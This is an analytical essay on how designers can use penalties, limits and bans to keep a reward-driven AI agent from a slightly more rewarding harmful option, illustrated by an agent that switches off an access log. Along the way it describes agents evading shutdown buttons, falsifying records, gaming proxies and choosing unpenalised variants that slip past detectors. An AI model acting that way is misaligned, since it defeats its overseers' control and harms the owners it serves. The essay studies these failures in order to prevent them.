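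Overpayment is risky too. Suppose the agent can provoke the programmers, which raises the probability of a press to 0.9 and lowers the agent's utility by 0.01 if it carries on. With a payment of c, it then expects 0.1 × 99.99 + 0.9·c, which beats doing nothing once c exceeds 100.0025. The payment is therefore safe only between 99.98 and 100.0025. Soares and colleagues say that an approximate payment may be enough when manipulation loses the agent a lot of utility, but that the payment must be more exact as that loss shrinks. If manipulation loses the agent nothing, any error in the payment can flip its choice, just as an arbitrarily small bonus breaks an exact tie between actions. Balanced payments don't give the agent a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to either option.

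Designers can easily get the payment wrong. They may not know what carrying on will be worth to the agent, and that value can change while the agent operates. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, which gives it much more to lose from a shutdown. Their remedy, a variation on Armstrong's, recalculates the payment for each action the agent might take. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, add that the calculation must use the agent's own estimate of how the world works, even where that estimate is wrong. If the agent expects 100 from carrying on but would really get 95, a payment of 95 matches the true value but still gives the agent a reason to block the shutdown button.

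*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) tests a simple version in which the compensating reward equals what the system would expect on reaching the button. In one example the system allows the shutdown, but avoiding the button would have left it slightly worse off. The paper concludes that this version doesn't reliably remove the incentive to go around the button.

Even perfect compensation leads to another near-tie. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent can make the machinery halt on a shutdown command, but this takes slightly more effort. They prove that the agent will leave the feature out, however little effort this saves and however large the penalty for the omission in the shutdown part of its utility function. The compensation cancels the penalty, so the agent compares the two designs only by their value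 when nobody presses the shutdown button. If the feature lowers normal reward by 0.01, the agent will omit it even if the penalty during a shutdown is 1,000.

### When the gap is large

Many harmful options are far from tied with the harmless ones. A shortcut is often tempting because it saves a lot of work, and Soares and colleagues warn that solutions the programmers never foresaw may be easier to carry out than the intended ones. If rewriting the query took two weeks, the reward for speed might put X ahead by 3.00, and a penalty of 0.03 would be far too small to reverse that.

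Harm can also raise the reward systematically, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the agent scores higher on the proxy by sacrificing things the proxy leaves out. Having many options doesn't close the resulting gap between the best harmful option and the best harmless one. If rewards range from 0 to 1 for harmless options and from 0 to 1.2 for harmful ones, the best harmful option will be about 0.2 ahead once there are enough of both.

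The gap can be just as large in the other direction. Switching off an access log might require a manager's approval or set off an alarm that interrupts the agent's work. If these obstacles reduce the agent's reward for X by 3.00, H has a much higher reward than X, and an error of 0.02 in favour of X doesn't change the agent's choice.

Binary rewards can also produce a large gap, because they tie only the methods that succeed. In the clinical trial that Li and colleagues simulated, honest screening can't reach the target. If the agent earned 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise, honest screening would earn 0 and falsifying records would earn 1, which is the largest gap such a reward allows. If there were enough eligible patients, both methods would earn 1.

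## How far can a small penalty be relied on?

When a harmful option and a harmless one have nearly equal reward, a small penalty on the harmful one is enough to change the agent's choice, and the agent loses very little by switching. Xu's tie-breaker result supports this for exact ties. At a near-tie, the penalty must exceed the reward gap.

The agent's performance falls only by the size of the gap, which is 0.2% of reward for the latency agent. If X had earned 13.00, moving to H would have lowered its reward by 23%.

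A small penalty also does little harm if it is applied to the wrong option. If the designers mistakenly subtract 0.03 from some other useful option, the agent will still take that option wherever it led the alternatives by more than 0.03 before the penalty.

Xu gives the practical example of a method by Aggarwal and Welleck for controlling how long a language model reasons. The model earns 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.0003 for every token by which it misses a requested length. The models learned to keep to the requested lengths and answered more mathematics problems correctly than a baseline with a hard token limit. But the penalty is small only for small misses. An answer 100 tokens off loses 0.03, while one 1,000 tokens off loses 0.3, almost a third of the reward for being correct.

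### When the designers misjudge the gap

Designers usually have to choose the penalty without knowing the exact gap. Suppose they estimate it at 0.02, and the actual gaps across decisions are normally distributed around that estimate with a standard deviation of 0.01. About two thirds of the gaps then lie between 0.01 and 0.03. The agent takes X whenever the actual gap exceeds the penalty.

| Penalty | Estimated margin | Chance of X in one decision | Chance of X at least once in 1,000 independent decisions |
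|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 50% | almost 100% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 15.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 2.3% | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.135% | 74% |
| 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.003% | 3% |
| 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.00003% | 0.03% |

The penalty of 0.03, which worked when the gap was exactly 0.02, now fails about one time in six. A penalty of 0.05 fails about once in 740 decisions, so the chance of getting through 1,000 independent decisions without a failure is (1 − 0.00135)^1000, or 26%. Over those 1,000 decisions, the owner can expect an average of 1.35 failures and a loss of about 67, while the agent earns about 10,000 for its work. This might be acceptable to an owner who can absorb an occasional loss of 50, but it shouldn't be to one who would be ruined by a single failure.

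According to the table, the designers can nearly eliminate the risk by raising the penalty to 0.07, which is still less than 1% of the reward for H. This result depends on the normal distribution, in which large errors are extremely rare. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance of an error at least k standard deviations above the average is at most 1/(1 + k²) for any distribution. For a penalty of 0.05, k is 3, so the limit is 10%, compared with 0.135% under the normal distribution. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.135% without knowing the shape of the distribution, the designers would need a penalty of about 0.29.

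A few unusual services could have the same effect. If one service in 100 has a query that is very hard to rewrite, the gap for that service might be 0.50. Raising the penalty from 0.07 to 0.40 would then leave the failure rate near 1%. Designers who had estimated the standard deviation from ordinary services would have no warning of this.

### When every decision shares the same error

So far we have assumed that the error varies independently from one decision to the next, as it might if some queries are harder to rewrite than others. But the designers may have made one mistake that affects every decision, such as giving too much weight to speed. If the gap is the same in all 1,000 decisions, the agent takes X either every time or never.

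With a penalty of 0.05, the agent has a 0.135% chance of switching off all 1,000 logs, for a loss of 50,000. Otherwise nothing goes wrong. The average loss is still about 67, but sharing the error makes a failure much less likely and much larger.

A shared error also makes tests less informative. Suppose the designers set the penalty at 0.03 and try the agent on 100 services. If the errors are independent, they should see about 16 failures, and the chance of seeing none is about three in 100 million. Seeing none would therefore be strong evidence that they had overestimated the risk. If all the services share one error, every test gives the same result as the first, so the chance of seeing no failures is 84%.

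Passing all 100 tests shows that H is ahead of X, but not by how much. An agent for which H leads by 0.0001 passes them all, just like one for which H leads by 0.03. Under the normal distribution, about 6% of the agents that pass have a lead of less than 0.002. If a later change to the response-time measurements adds 0.002 to the reward for X, each of these agents will start switching off logs at every service. Failed tests can mislead designers too, since an agent that fails all 100 may need only a slightly larger penalty.

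Designers can learn more by testing with a lower penalty than they plan to use. If the agent takes H at a penalty of 0.03, the shared gap is no larger than 0.03, so a penalty of 0.05 gives a margin of at least 0.02. This works only if the gap stays the same after the tests.

### Harmful options without a penalty

The calculations above assume that the penalty applies to every harmful option. But the agent could disable the access log in many ways. It could switch the log off, send the entries to a file that the system immediately deletes, or record only one request in a million. Suppose there are ten such ways, each with a reward of about 10.02, and the designers subtract 1.00 for nine of them. The agent takes the tenth and still earns about 10.02, and the owner still loses 50. Raising the penalty on the other nine to a million wouldn't change the agent's choice.

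*Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this as a foreseeable problem with using penalties to remove bad behaviour, because the next-best option may be very similar to the old one but avoid the penalty. A post on the same problem, *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, warns that the replacement may be just as dangerous. The counterargument presented alongside it is that people who patch today's chatbots know these systems well enough to write fairly general patches.

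The more variants there are, the more likely the designers are to miss one. If there are ten, and the designers have a 90% chance of thinking of each one independently of the others, they have only a 35% chance of covering them all. Even if they do, the risk is higher than with a single variant if the ten gaps have independent errors, because the agent will pick whichever variant the errors favour most. At a penalty of 0.05, the chance that at least one variant beats H is 1.3%, ten times the chance for a single variant.

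On the other hand, the designers don't need to penalise variants that score below H. X leads H by only 0.02, so a variant that takes slightly more work may already score below H. If the tenth variant earned 9.95, the agent would choose H once the other nine carried penalties. The narrow gap that lets a small penalty work also limits how much effort the agent will spend on getting around it.

Penalising the result instead of the method would cover more variants. The designers could subtract reward whenever the service answers a request without keeping a record of it, however the agent brought this about. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) examine a similar choice in law enforcement in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. In their example, a factory's pollution depends on whether it has a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases, and on how well the staff maintain it. Inspectors can easily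 check whether the scrubber is there, but perhaps not how well it is maintained. If the factory is fined only for having no scrubber, it has too little reason to maintain one. If it must pay for all the pollution damage, it has a reason both to install a scrubber and to maintain it.

But the authorities can't always observe the harm. Polinsky and Shavell point out that it may be easier to check whether an oil shipper maintains its tanks than to find out which ship leaked. Penalising an act can also require smaller sanctions than penalising the harm. If a substandard tank has a 10% chance of causing $10 million of damage, the right fine is $1 million for using the tank or $10 million for a spill, and the owner may be unable to pay $10 million.

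Designers may have only indirect evidence of the method or the result. Xu reviews experiments in which penalising visible signs of a behaviour changed its form but did not eliminate it.

### Why not use a very large penalty?

If a detector always recognises X and never mistakes H for it, a penalty of 1,000 is safer than one of 0.03. It gives a margin of 999.98 and doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the agent takes H and never incurs the penalty. If the task reward must stay between 0 and 20, any penalty over 20 outweighs every possible gap. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) recommends a bounded task reward for a similar reason. The bound prevents an AI from accepting a large penalty in return for an even larger gain.

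Real detectors make mistakes. Suppose that one flags X 90% of the time and wrongly flags H 1% of the time, and that the agent can also do nothing, which earns zero and never triggers the detector. With F for the penalty, the expected rewards are

- H: 10.00 − 0.01·F
- X: 10.02 − 0.90·F
- nothing: 0.

| Penalty F | H | X | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.9998 | 10.002 | X |
| 0.03 | 9.9997 | 9.993 | H |
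| 50 | 9.50 | −34.98 | H |
| 2,000 | −10.00 | −1,789.98 | nothing |

The agent takes H for any penalty between about 0.0225 and 1,000. Above 1,000, the expected penalty from false alarms outweighs the reward for even honest work, so the agent leaves the service as it is. The log stays on, but the owner gets no benefit from the agent.

With a detector this accurate, designers can raise the penalty a long way before they reach that point. A less accurate detector leaves less room. If it flags X 70% of the time and H 20% of the time, the agent chooses H only for penalties between 0.04 and 50. If it flags both half the time, no penalty makes the agent choose H, because X stays 0.02 ahead of H until the agent gives up on both.

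Armstrong and Levinstein discuss a more general penalty on any large effect on the world. Their AI maximises u − μ·R, where u is its reward for the task, R measures its impact, and μ sets how much the impact counts. If μ is very large, the AI does nothing, so designers might lower μ gradually until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI could do nothing for a million steps and then become dangerous at the next, without first being useful.

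This can happen with the latency agent. Suppose R counts changed files and comes to 1.000 for H and 1.001 for X. The agent prefers H to X only if μ is above 20, since 0.02 divided by the 0.001 difference in R is 20. But it prefers H to doing nothing only if μ is below 10, so no value of μ satisfies both conditions. As the designers lower μ, the agent does nothing until μ reaches about 10.01, and then it switches off the log. If R were 2 for X instead, any μ between 0.02 and 10 would work. A safe range therefore exists only if the penalty is sufficiently larger for harmful effects than for harmless ones.

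*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes the same difficulty in chaotic environments, where any action can have large and unpredictable effects. If the impact measure doesn't distinguish these effects from real damage, a penalty strong enough to restrain the agent stops it from acting at all, while a weaker one may fail to prevent the damage.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) trained agents to build or remove patterns in a simulated world while avoiding side effects. Penalties for side effects almost always reduced the agents' performance on the task. Some agents became "too conservative or too inept" to finish a level within the 1,000-step limit. The results don't separate these two causes, so they don't show how often the penalty alone stopped an agent from working.

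### Setting the penalty by the harm

Designers therefore need a penalty large enough to withstand errors in the gap, but not so large that false alarms stop useful work. The economics of law enforcement supplies a formula. Let h be the harm from X, q the probability that anyone checks what the agent did, a the probability that a check misses X, and c the probability that a check wrongly flags H. With a penalty of F, the agent expects to lose q·(1 − a)·F if it takes X and q·c·F if it takes H. The difference between these amounts is what deters it, so it takes X only if the gap is larger than

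q·(1 − a − c)·F.

To make the agent take the harm fully into account, the designers set this equal to h, which gives

F = h / (q·(1 − a − c)).

Polinsky and Shavell derive this rule for fines on people who might break the law. Without errors, it reduces to h/q, the harm divided by the probability of being caught. *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) mentions that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham essentially noted that version in 1789. Both kinds of error call for a larger fine, because a missed offence lowers the expected fine for breaking the law and a false alarm raises the expected fine for obeying it, so either one narrows the difference between the two.

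The formula for the penalty doesn't include the reward gap. For the more accurate detector above, which checks every decision, a harm of 50 gives a penalty of 50/0.89, or about 56. This penalty keeps the log on at services with gaps of 0.02, 0.50 and 3.00, and the designers don't need to know which service has which gap. Their estimate of the harm can also be far off. If they estimate 5 instead of 50, the penalty is about 5.6, which is still more than any of the three services needs. At a penalty of 56, false alarms reduce the expected reward for H by only 0.56.

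The formula allows the agent to take X if it gains more than 50. Polinsky and Shavell count an offender's gain as a benefit to society, so they regard such an offence as worthwhile. They note that some writers object, and that excluding these gains would justify stronger deterrence. The objection is especially strong for an AI agent with a proxy reward, because if X suddenly appeared to be worth 60 more than H, the most likely explanation might be another reward error. Designers who distrust the proxy therefore have reason to set the penalty above the formula's value, as far as false alarms allow, or to forbid X outright.

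If the designers check only one decision in 100, the formula gives a penalty of about 5,600. Even with this penalty, the agent expects to lose only 0.56 to false alarms if it takes H. Whether a penalty is too large depends on its size multiplied by the probability of a check. Polinsky and Shavell explain that an authority can save money by checking less often and fining more heavily, an argument they credit to the economist Gary Becker. The argument is weaker for people, because offenders have limited wealth and dislike risk. Neither is true of an agent that maximises expected reward and can lose any number of points.

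With a poor detector, even the recommended penalty can be too large. If the detector flags X 70% of the time and H 20% of the time, the formula gives a penalty of 100. H then has an expected reward of −10, so the agent does nothing. Polinsky and Shavell mention subsidising the legitimate activity as a remedy. If the agent receives 20 whenever it works on a service, H is worth 10.00 again and X is worth 10.02 − 70 + 20, or −39.98, which are their true rewards. But the designers must give the bonus only for real work, or the agent will collect 20 for doing nothing.

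*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses an automatic grader's two error rates to make a training reward correct on average. Training can tolerate a fair amount of this error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the peak score on programming tests was 0.892 when the grader made each kind of error 5% of the time, 0.869 at 30% and 0.781 at 50%. Each figure comes from only one or two runs.

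When false alarms do serious damage, the best penalty may not rise in proportion to the harm it is meant to prevent. Rasmusen (1995), in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm*, gives an example in which a low penalty deters casual offenders and only a very high one deters serious offenders. As the harm from each crime rises from 15 to 16, the best penalty jumps from 3.20 to 21.91, while the total cost to society rises only from 2,096 to 2,125. The legislator is nearly indifferent between the two penalties, so a small change in the harm reverses their order, and choosing the wrong one would raise the total cost by less than 2%. Similarly, if most services had gaps near 0.02 and a few had gaps near 3.00, the designers might do best with a penalty below 0.10 until the harm was serious enough to justify one above 3.00.

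More harmful acts should still carry higher penalties than less harmful ones. Suppose that at one service the agent can reach the latency target only by tampering with the log. It can switch the log off for a reward of 10.02, or also delete the old entries for 10.03, which raises the owner's loss from 50 to 500. An expected penalty of 5 for any kind of tampering leaves the two options almost tied, with net rewards of 5.02 and 5.03, so the agent deletes the entries. Raising the penalty for deletion to 6 would make the agent switch the log off without deleting anything, and penalties equal to the harm would make it leave the log alone. Polinsky and Shavell call the effect of the higher penalty for deletion marginal deterrence, and illustrate it with a kidnapper who has less reason to kill the victim if murder carries a heavier sentence.

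All these calculations assume the agent can't predict the detector's mistakes. If it can predict them, it can choose a version of X that the detector always misses. A detector that catches 90% of versions then gives no protection against the one the agent picks, and increasing the penalty doesn't help.

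## When is a limit or a ban more reliable than a penalty?

People can sometimes tolerate a harmful option in small amounts. Suppose the service's owner can use a backup to recover up to 30 hours of missing log entries in every 100, but loses 50 for each further hour without a log. The agent again divides 100 hours between H, which keeps the log on, and X, which switches it off and earns 0.02 more per hour. The owner does best with 30 hours of X, which gains some speed and loses no records.

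No fixed penalty reliably produces this plan, because the agent moves all its hours at once when the penalty crosses 0.02.

| Rule | Hours of X | Agent's reward | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.019 | 100 | 1,000.1 | 3,500 |
| Penalty of 0.020 | any number | 1,000.0 | 0 to 3,500 |
| Penalty of 0.021 | 0 | 1,000.0 | 0 |
| Limit of 30 hours | 30 | 1,000.6 | 0 |

When two options are perfect substitutes, a penalty can switch the agent entirely from one to the other, but it can't reliably produce a chosen mix. A limit can. If the agent maximises 1,000 + 0.02·x and x is limited to 30, it chooses 30.

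A limit is also less sensitive to mistakes. If the designers set it at 33 hours by accident, the agent takes three hours too many and the owner loses 150. If they set the penalty at 0.019 instead of 0.021, the owner loses 3,500.

In this example, though, the owner could settle for the penalty of 0.021. The agent then takes no X, which gives up only 0.6 of reward out of 1,000.6. When two options are nearly tied, using too little of the harmful one loses little reward. A limit is more valuable when using too much and using too little would both cause large losses.

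### Constrained Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning researchers usually model an agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of situations, actions, a reward for each action and the probabilities of what happens next. A constrained MDP has several reward functions. One sets the objective and the others restrict what the policy may do, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains.

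*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a compact definition. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises its return J(π) while keeping a cumulative cost J_C(π) at or below a limit d. For the latency agent, J could be the average reward per hour, J_C the share of hours without a log, and d 0.30. A common way to solve the problem is to rewrite it as

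max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d).

The number λ (lambda) is a Lagrange multiplier. At any fixed value, it acts as an ordinary penalty of λ per unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ, which tends to rise while the agent is over the limit and fall while it is under.

The correct multiplier for the latency agent is 0.02, which is also the switch point, so designers who used exactly that value as a fixed penalty could not be sure of getting 30%. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls this mistake the scalarization fallacy. Every ordinary MDP has a best policy that involves no randomness, but the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to be random, for example taking X with probability 0.3. The exception is when the limit is close to the lowest or highest possible value, so a fixed penalty can replace a limit of 0% but not one of 30%.

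Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, place constrained problems in a wider class of goals and show that an unchanging reward function can't express this class in general.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a patrolling agent for which both extremes fail. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in region R₁, at least a third in region R₂, and as much of the remaining time as possible in a base, R₀. From the base it must move to one of the two regions, and from either region it can stay or return to base. If it chooses between its available moves with equal probability, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

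No fixed set of rewards for the three places can ensure this. If either region has a higher reward than the base, the agent moves to the region with the highest reward and stays there. If the base has a higher reward than both regions, the agent returns to the base every second step, so it spends only half its time in the two regions combined instead of the required two thirds. If all three rewards are equal, every policy is equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose the right one.

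Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by letting the multipliers keep changing while the agent operates. In the latency example, suppose the designers update the penalty once a day by subtracting 0.30 from that day's share of X and adding 0.01 times the result. The penalty then rises by 0.007 after a day of only X and falls by 0.003 after a day of only H. If it starts at zero, the agent takes X for three days, at penalties of 0, 0.007 and 0.014, and switches to H on the fourth, at 0.021. The penalty then hovers around 0.02. For its rises and falls to balance, the agent must take X on three days for every seven of H.

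The agent never learns a 30% policy here. On any given day it does only one thing, and if the designers stopped updating the penalty, it would stay at that extreme. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if some policy satisfies the limits with some margin, the long-run averages satisfy them too, and the main reward comes close to the best possible. But a long-run average can meet a limit even when the agent violates it early on. The latency agent kept no log for the first three days, and a backup that covers 30 hours in every 100 wouldn't have been enough.

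The owner could avoid this by having a separate program enforce a quota. Once the agent has used its 30 hours, the program would no longer switch off the log.

### The case for constraints in deep learning

Many developers train neural networks with fixed penalties even when they have a definite requirement. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that this is often the wrong default if the requirement isn't negotiable.

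They give an example in which a penalty fails even at its switch point. The task is to make cos(x) as small as possible, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.3, the answer is x ≈ 0.305. A designer who replaces the limit with a penalty minimises cos(x) + c·sin(x) instead. For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin(x) is 1, far over the limit. For any c above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin(x) is 0. At c = 1 the two ends tie with a score of 1, and every point between them scores worse (1.41 at the halfway point). So no value of c makes the desired answer optimal, whereas in the latency example the 30% mix ties for best at a penalty of 0.02.

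Ramirez and colleagues also trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, with 54% at a coefficient of 1, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 values as step sizes for adjusting a multiplier during training, and 15 of them brought the average to the target. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the closest penalty. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty between 1 and 2.15, which would mean that the average rose over a narrow range of coefficients rather than jumping past the target. The result shows that the multiplier was much easier to tune, but it doesn't rule out a penalty that works.

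Limits also make it clearer what the designers want. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) points out that requiring a classifier to find 80% of the relevant cases in India means the same thing however many other requirements there are, whereas the weights on several penalties can interact unpredictably. According to Ramirez and colleagues, limits also improve accountability. Raising a limit from 30% to 40% visibly relaxes the requirement, while a developer can pass off lowering a penalty as routine tuning.

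They recommend penalties for mere preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold. For example, an owner who loses 50 for every unlogged hour, with no backup, has no reason to single out 30% as a threshold.

### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

A government that wants less pollution can tax it or cap it. The economist Martin Weitzman compared these methods in 1974. With full information and well-behaved costs and benefits, every cap has a tax that achieves the same result, Weitzman argues in *Prices vs. Quantities*, so any advantage of one over the other must come from uncertainty. He measures the advantage of a price by

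Δ ≈ σ²·B″/(2·C″²) + σ²/(2·C″).

The formula concerns the amount q of something desirable, such as clean air or, in the latency example, hours with the log on.

- Δ is the expected gain from setting a price instead of ordering a quantity. If it is negative, the quantity order is better.
- B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit, which is the benefit of one more unit. It is negative or zero, because extra units become less valuable or stay equally valuable.
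- C″ is the slope of the marginal cost, which is the producer's cost of one more unit. It is positive.
- σ² is the variance of the planners' error about the marginal cost.

The producer keeps producing until the marginal cost equals the price, so if the marginal cost is higher than expected by α, the producer stops α/C″ units short of the plan. Cutting back when costs are high brings a gain of α²/(2·C″), but missing the planned amount also changes the benefit by B″·α²/(2·C″²), which is a loss if B″ is negative. The average of α² is σ², so averaging the sum of these two terms gives Weitzman's formula.

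The producer's shortfall, α/C″, grows without limit as C″ approaches zero. Suppose the planners typically misjudge the marginal cost by 0.01 and B″ is −0.001.

| Slope of marginal cost, C″ | Typical error in quantity under a price | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 hour | +0.0045 |
| 0.001 | 10 hours | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 100 hours | −4.5 |

Setting a price works slightly better than setting a quantity when the marginal cost curve is steep, but far worse when it is nearly flat. Weitzman concludes that prices can be a disastrous choice more often than quantities can, and he expects planners who are unsure of the slopes to prefer quantities in many cases.

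Each hour with the log on costs the latency agent 0.02 in reward, which it gives up by not using X. This cost is the same for all 100 hours, so C″ is zero. Weitzman writes that a price can't control output at all in this case unless some hidden factor keeps costs from being flat. His formula gives Δ = −∞, although the agent's actual error can't exceed 100 hours.

But flat costs alone don't make a limit better. If every unlogged hour costs the owner 50, the marginal benefit of logging is constant and B″ is zero. By the formula, a price is then better for any positive C″, however small. The right price is 50, which is so far above the gap of 0.02 that an error of 0.01 doesn't matter. This agrees with Polinsky and Shavell's rule of setting the penalty by the harm. With the backup, by contrast, the harm from another unlogged hour jumps from 0 to 50 after the thirtieth. The benefit is therefore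 sharply kinked, a case in which Weitzman recommends quantities. His example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would attract the cheapest ones, but it could bring too few planes, which would be disastrous.

Prices become more attractive when many producers have independent costs, because their errors partly cancel out and those with low costs produce more. If all the costs move together, the calculation is the same as for a single producer. A thousand copies of one AI agent with the same faulty reward are closer to this second case, so having many of them is little reason to prefer a penalty.

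Weitzman compares a single price with a single quantity because both are simple and widely used, and he acknowledges that a two-tier price might do better. Kaplow and Shavell develop this objection in *The Superiority of Corrective Taxes* (2002), arguing that taxes equal to the expected harm, with a rate that varies with the amount if necessary, are better than quantity limits even when the harm is uncertain, because they use what firms know about their own costs. For the latency agent, such a tax would be zero for the first 30 hours of X and 50 for each hour after that. The agent would stop at 30, as it does under a limit.

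The tax and the limit produce different behavior only if the gap rises above 50, for example because of a large reward error. The agent then switches off the log for all 100 hours under the tax, but still stops at 30 hours under the limit.

### Why an employer might pay a fixed wage

Weitzman observes that companies almost never use internal prices to direct their own resources. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom offer one explanation for why employers rely so heavily on fixed wages and rules. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), they model a worker who divides her effort among several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. In the central version of the model, her personal cost depends only on her total effort, C(t₁ + t₂). Moving an hour from one task to another doesn't change that cost, so the tasks are perfect substitutes in her cost function. She also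 enjoys some work, and will put in a certain number of hours without extra pay.

Suppose a homeowner hires a builder. Let t₁ be the effort he puts into courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't measure, and t₂ the effort he puts into finishing on time, which she can. If she pays a bonus of α for each unit of measured punctuality μ(t₂), the builder maximises

α·μ(t₂) − C(t₁ + t₂).

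The homeowner pays the builder a bonus for each hour he spends on punctuality but nothing extra for care, though both tire him equally. He therefore puts no effort into care, however small the bonus is. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless if done with no care, and prove that the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. With a fixed fee, he is indifferent about how to divide his hours, so he is willing to follow the homeowner's instructions.

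The extra 0.02 for speed affects the latency agent the way the bonus affects the builder. Without it, H and X would both earn 10.00. The model assumes that the builder settles such a tie by doing as he is told, but a maximiser has no reason to do so unless its designers add a rule requiring it.

A fixed wage isn't always best. If the tasks compete only partly for the worker's effort, and the employer can measure one of them perfectly and the other not at all, the best bonus for the measured task is

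α₁ = B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the curvature of the worker's cost function, is the effort she withdraws from the unmeasured task for each unit she adds to the measured one. For example, a teacher's work may include raising test results, which can be measured, and encouraging curiosity, which can't. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and the ratio is 0.5, the best bonus for test results is 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6. If B₂ is 20, the best bonus is zero, and if B₂ is higher than that, the best bonus is negative. If the two tasks help each other, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be larger than 10.

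### Excluding an activity instead of pricing it

Holmstrom and Milgrom also examine when an employer should forbid an activity outright. They assume a ban is easier to enforce than a partial limit. For example, an office can forbid personal phone calls more easily than it can hold them to 2% of working time.

In an invented example, an hour of the employer's task is worth 10 to her, and she pays the worker 4 for it. The worker could also spend t hours on a private activity that brings him 12·t − t². He spends four hours on it, stopping when its marginal value falls to his hourly wage of 4. Those four hours bring him 32 but would have produced 40 on the employer's task, so a ban raises their combined gain by 8. One hour of the private activity, worth 11, would be ideal, but the employer can't enforce a one-hour limit.

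Raising his pay to 9 an hour would also work. He would then spend only an hour and a half on the private activity, which brings 15.75 instead of 15, so the employer should allow it. But high pay for measured performance becomes expensive when the measurements are poor, because the worker's income then depends heavily on luck. The paper says, "Constraints are substitutes for performance incentives". When performance is harder to measure, the best rate of pay is lower and the employer should exclude more activities.

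An AI agent may not be averse to risk, so this argument may not apply to it. But Holmstrom and Milgrom note that weak incentives can also be best when a worker can waste resources on manipulating the measure. That concern does apply to an agent with a proxy reward.

Designers can exclude X by removing the agent's permission to change log settings. The agent then can't take X, whether the proxy overrates it by 0.02 or by 3,000. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that when an employer can divide work between two people, one should get the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, so that strong rewards for the easily measured tasks don't draw effort away from the others. This suggests giving the log settings to a separate agent whose reward doesn't depend on speed.

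Banning an activity can also mean losing something valuable. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the employer may have to forbid the more valuable of two private activities because it tempts the worker to spend too much time on it.

### Absolute constraints for AI agents

A ban can also be part of how the agent makes decisions. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes training AI systems to refuse certain acts whatever the benefits. His agent compares its options first by how well they uphold its duties, and considers their other value only to break ties. If keeping the log is a duty, no amount of reward for X can make up for switching the log off.

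Barrington's main argument is about acts such as killing millions of people. If an AI concludes that it should do this, either its designers would want it to, or its goals are wrong. Suppose the prior probability is one in a million that the designers would want it and one in a thousand that the goals are wrong. The odds are then 1,000 to 1 that the goals are wrong, so a ban prevents far more mistakes than it causes. The argument is weaker for minor harms, which people might well accept for a good reason.

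Absolute constraints would also avoid the need for exact compensating rewards, which the proposals by Armstrong and by Soares and colleagues rely on to make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. An agent with a duty not to interfere may strongly prefer that nobody press the button, but still leave it alone. Designers would still have to specify the duty precisely and train it into the agent, which Barrington accepts is a hard problem.

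Almost anything the latency agent does carries some risk to the log. If the duty forbids every such risk, the agent can't work, and if it forbids only guaranteed loss, the agent may take a 99% risk. Barrington solves this by rounding the expected violation. If losing a log counts as 1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.02, a 0.9% risk rounds to 0, and the agent may take it for other benefits. A 1.1% risk rounds to 0.02, so the agent rejects it if a safer option rounds to 0.

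This creates a new switch point, at a risk of 1%. The agent can be moved across it by an error in the estimated risk, but not by an error in the reward. If the true risk is 1.1% and the agent estimates 0.9%, it may take the option for a gain of 0.02. The expected loss to the owner is then 0.55, compared with 50 from choosing X outright, so a slight misjudgement here does much less damage than one at the original switch point. A badly wrong estimate, such as 0.9% for a risk of 90%, is still dangerous.

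Barrington rounds the expected violation rather than the probability so that severity counts. A one-in-a-million risk of killing one person rounds to zero, but the same risk of killing a billion people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, which does not round to zero.

Small risks can also accumulate. If each of 200 independent decisions has a 0.5% risk of losing a log, each passes the test, but the chance of losing at least one log is 63%. Barrington suggests rounding more finely after the agent has taken some risk, so that later decisions must meet a stricter standard.

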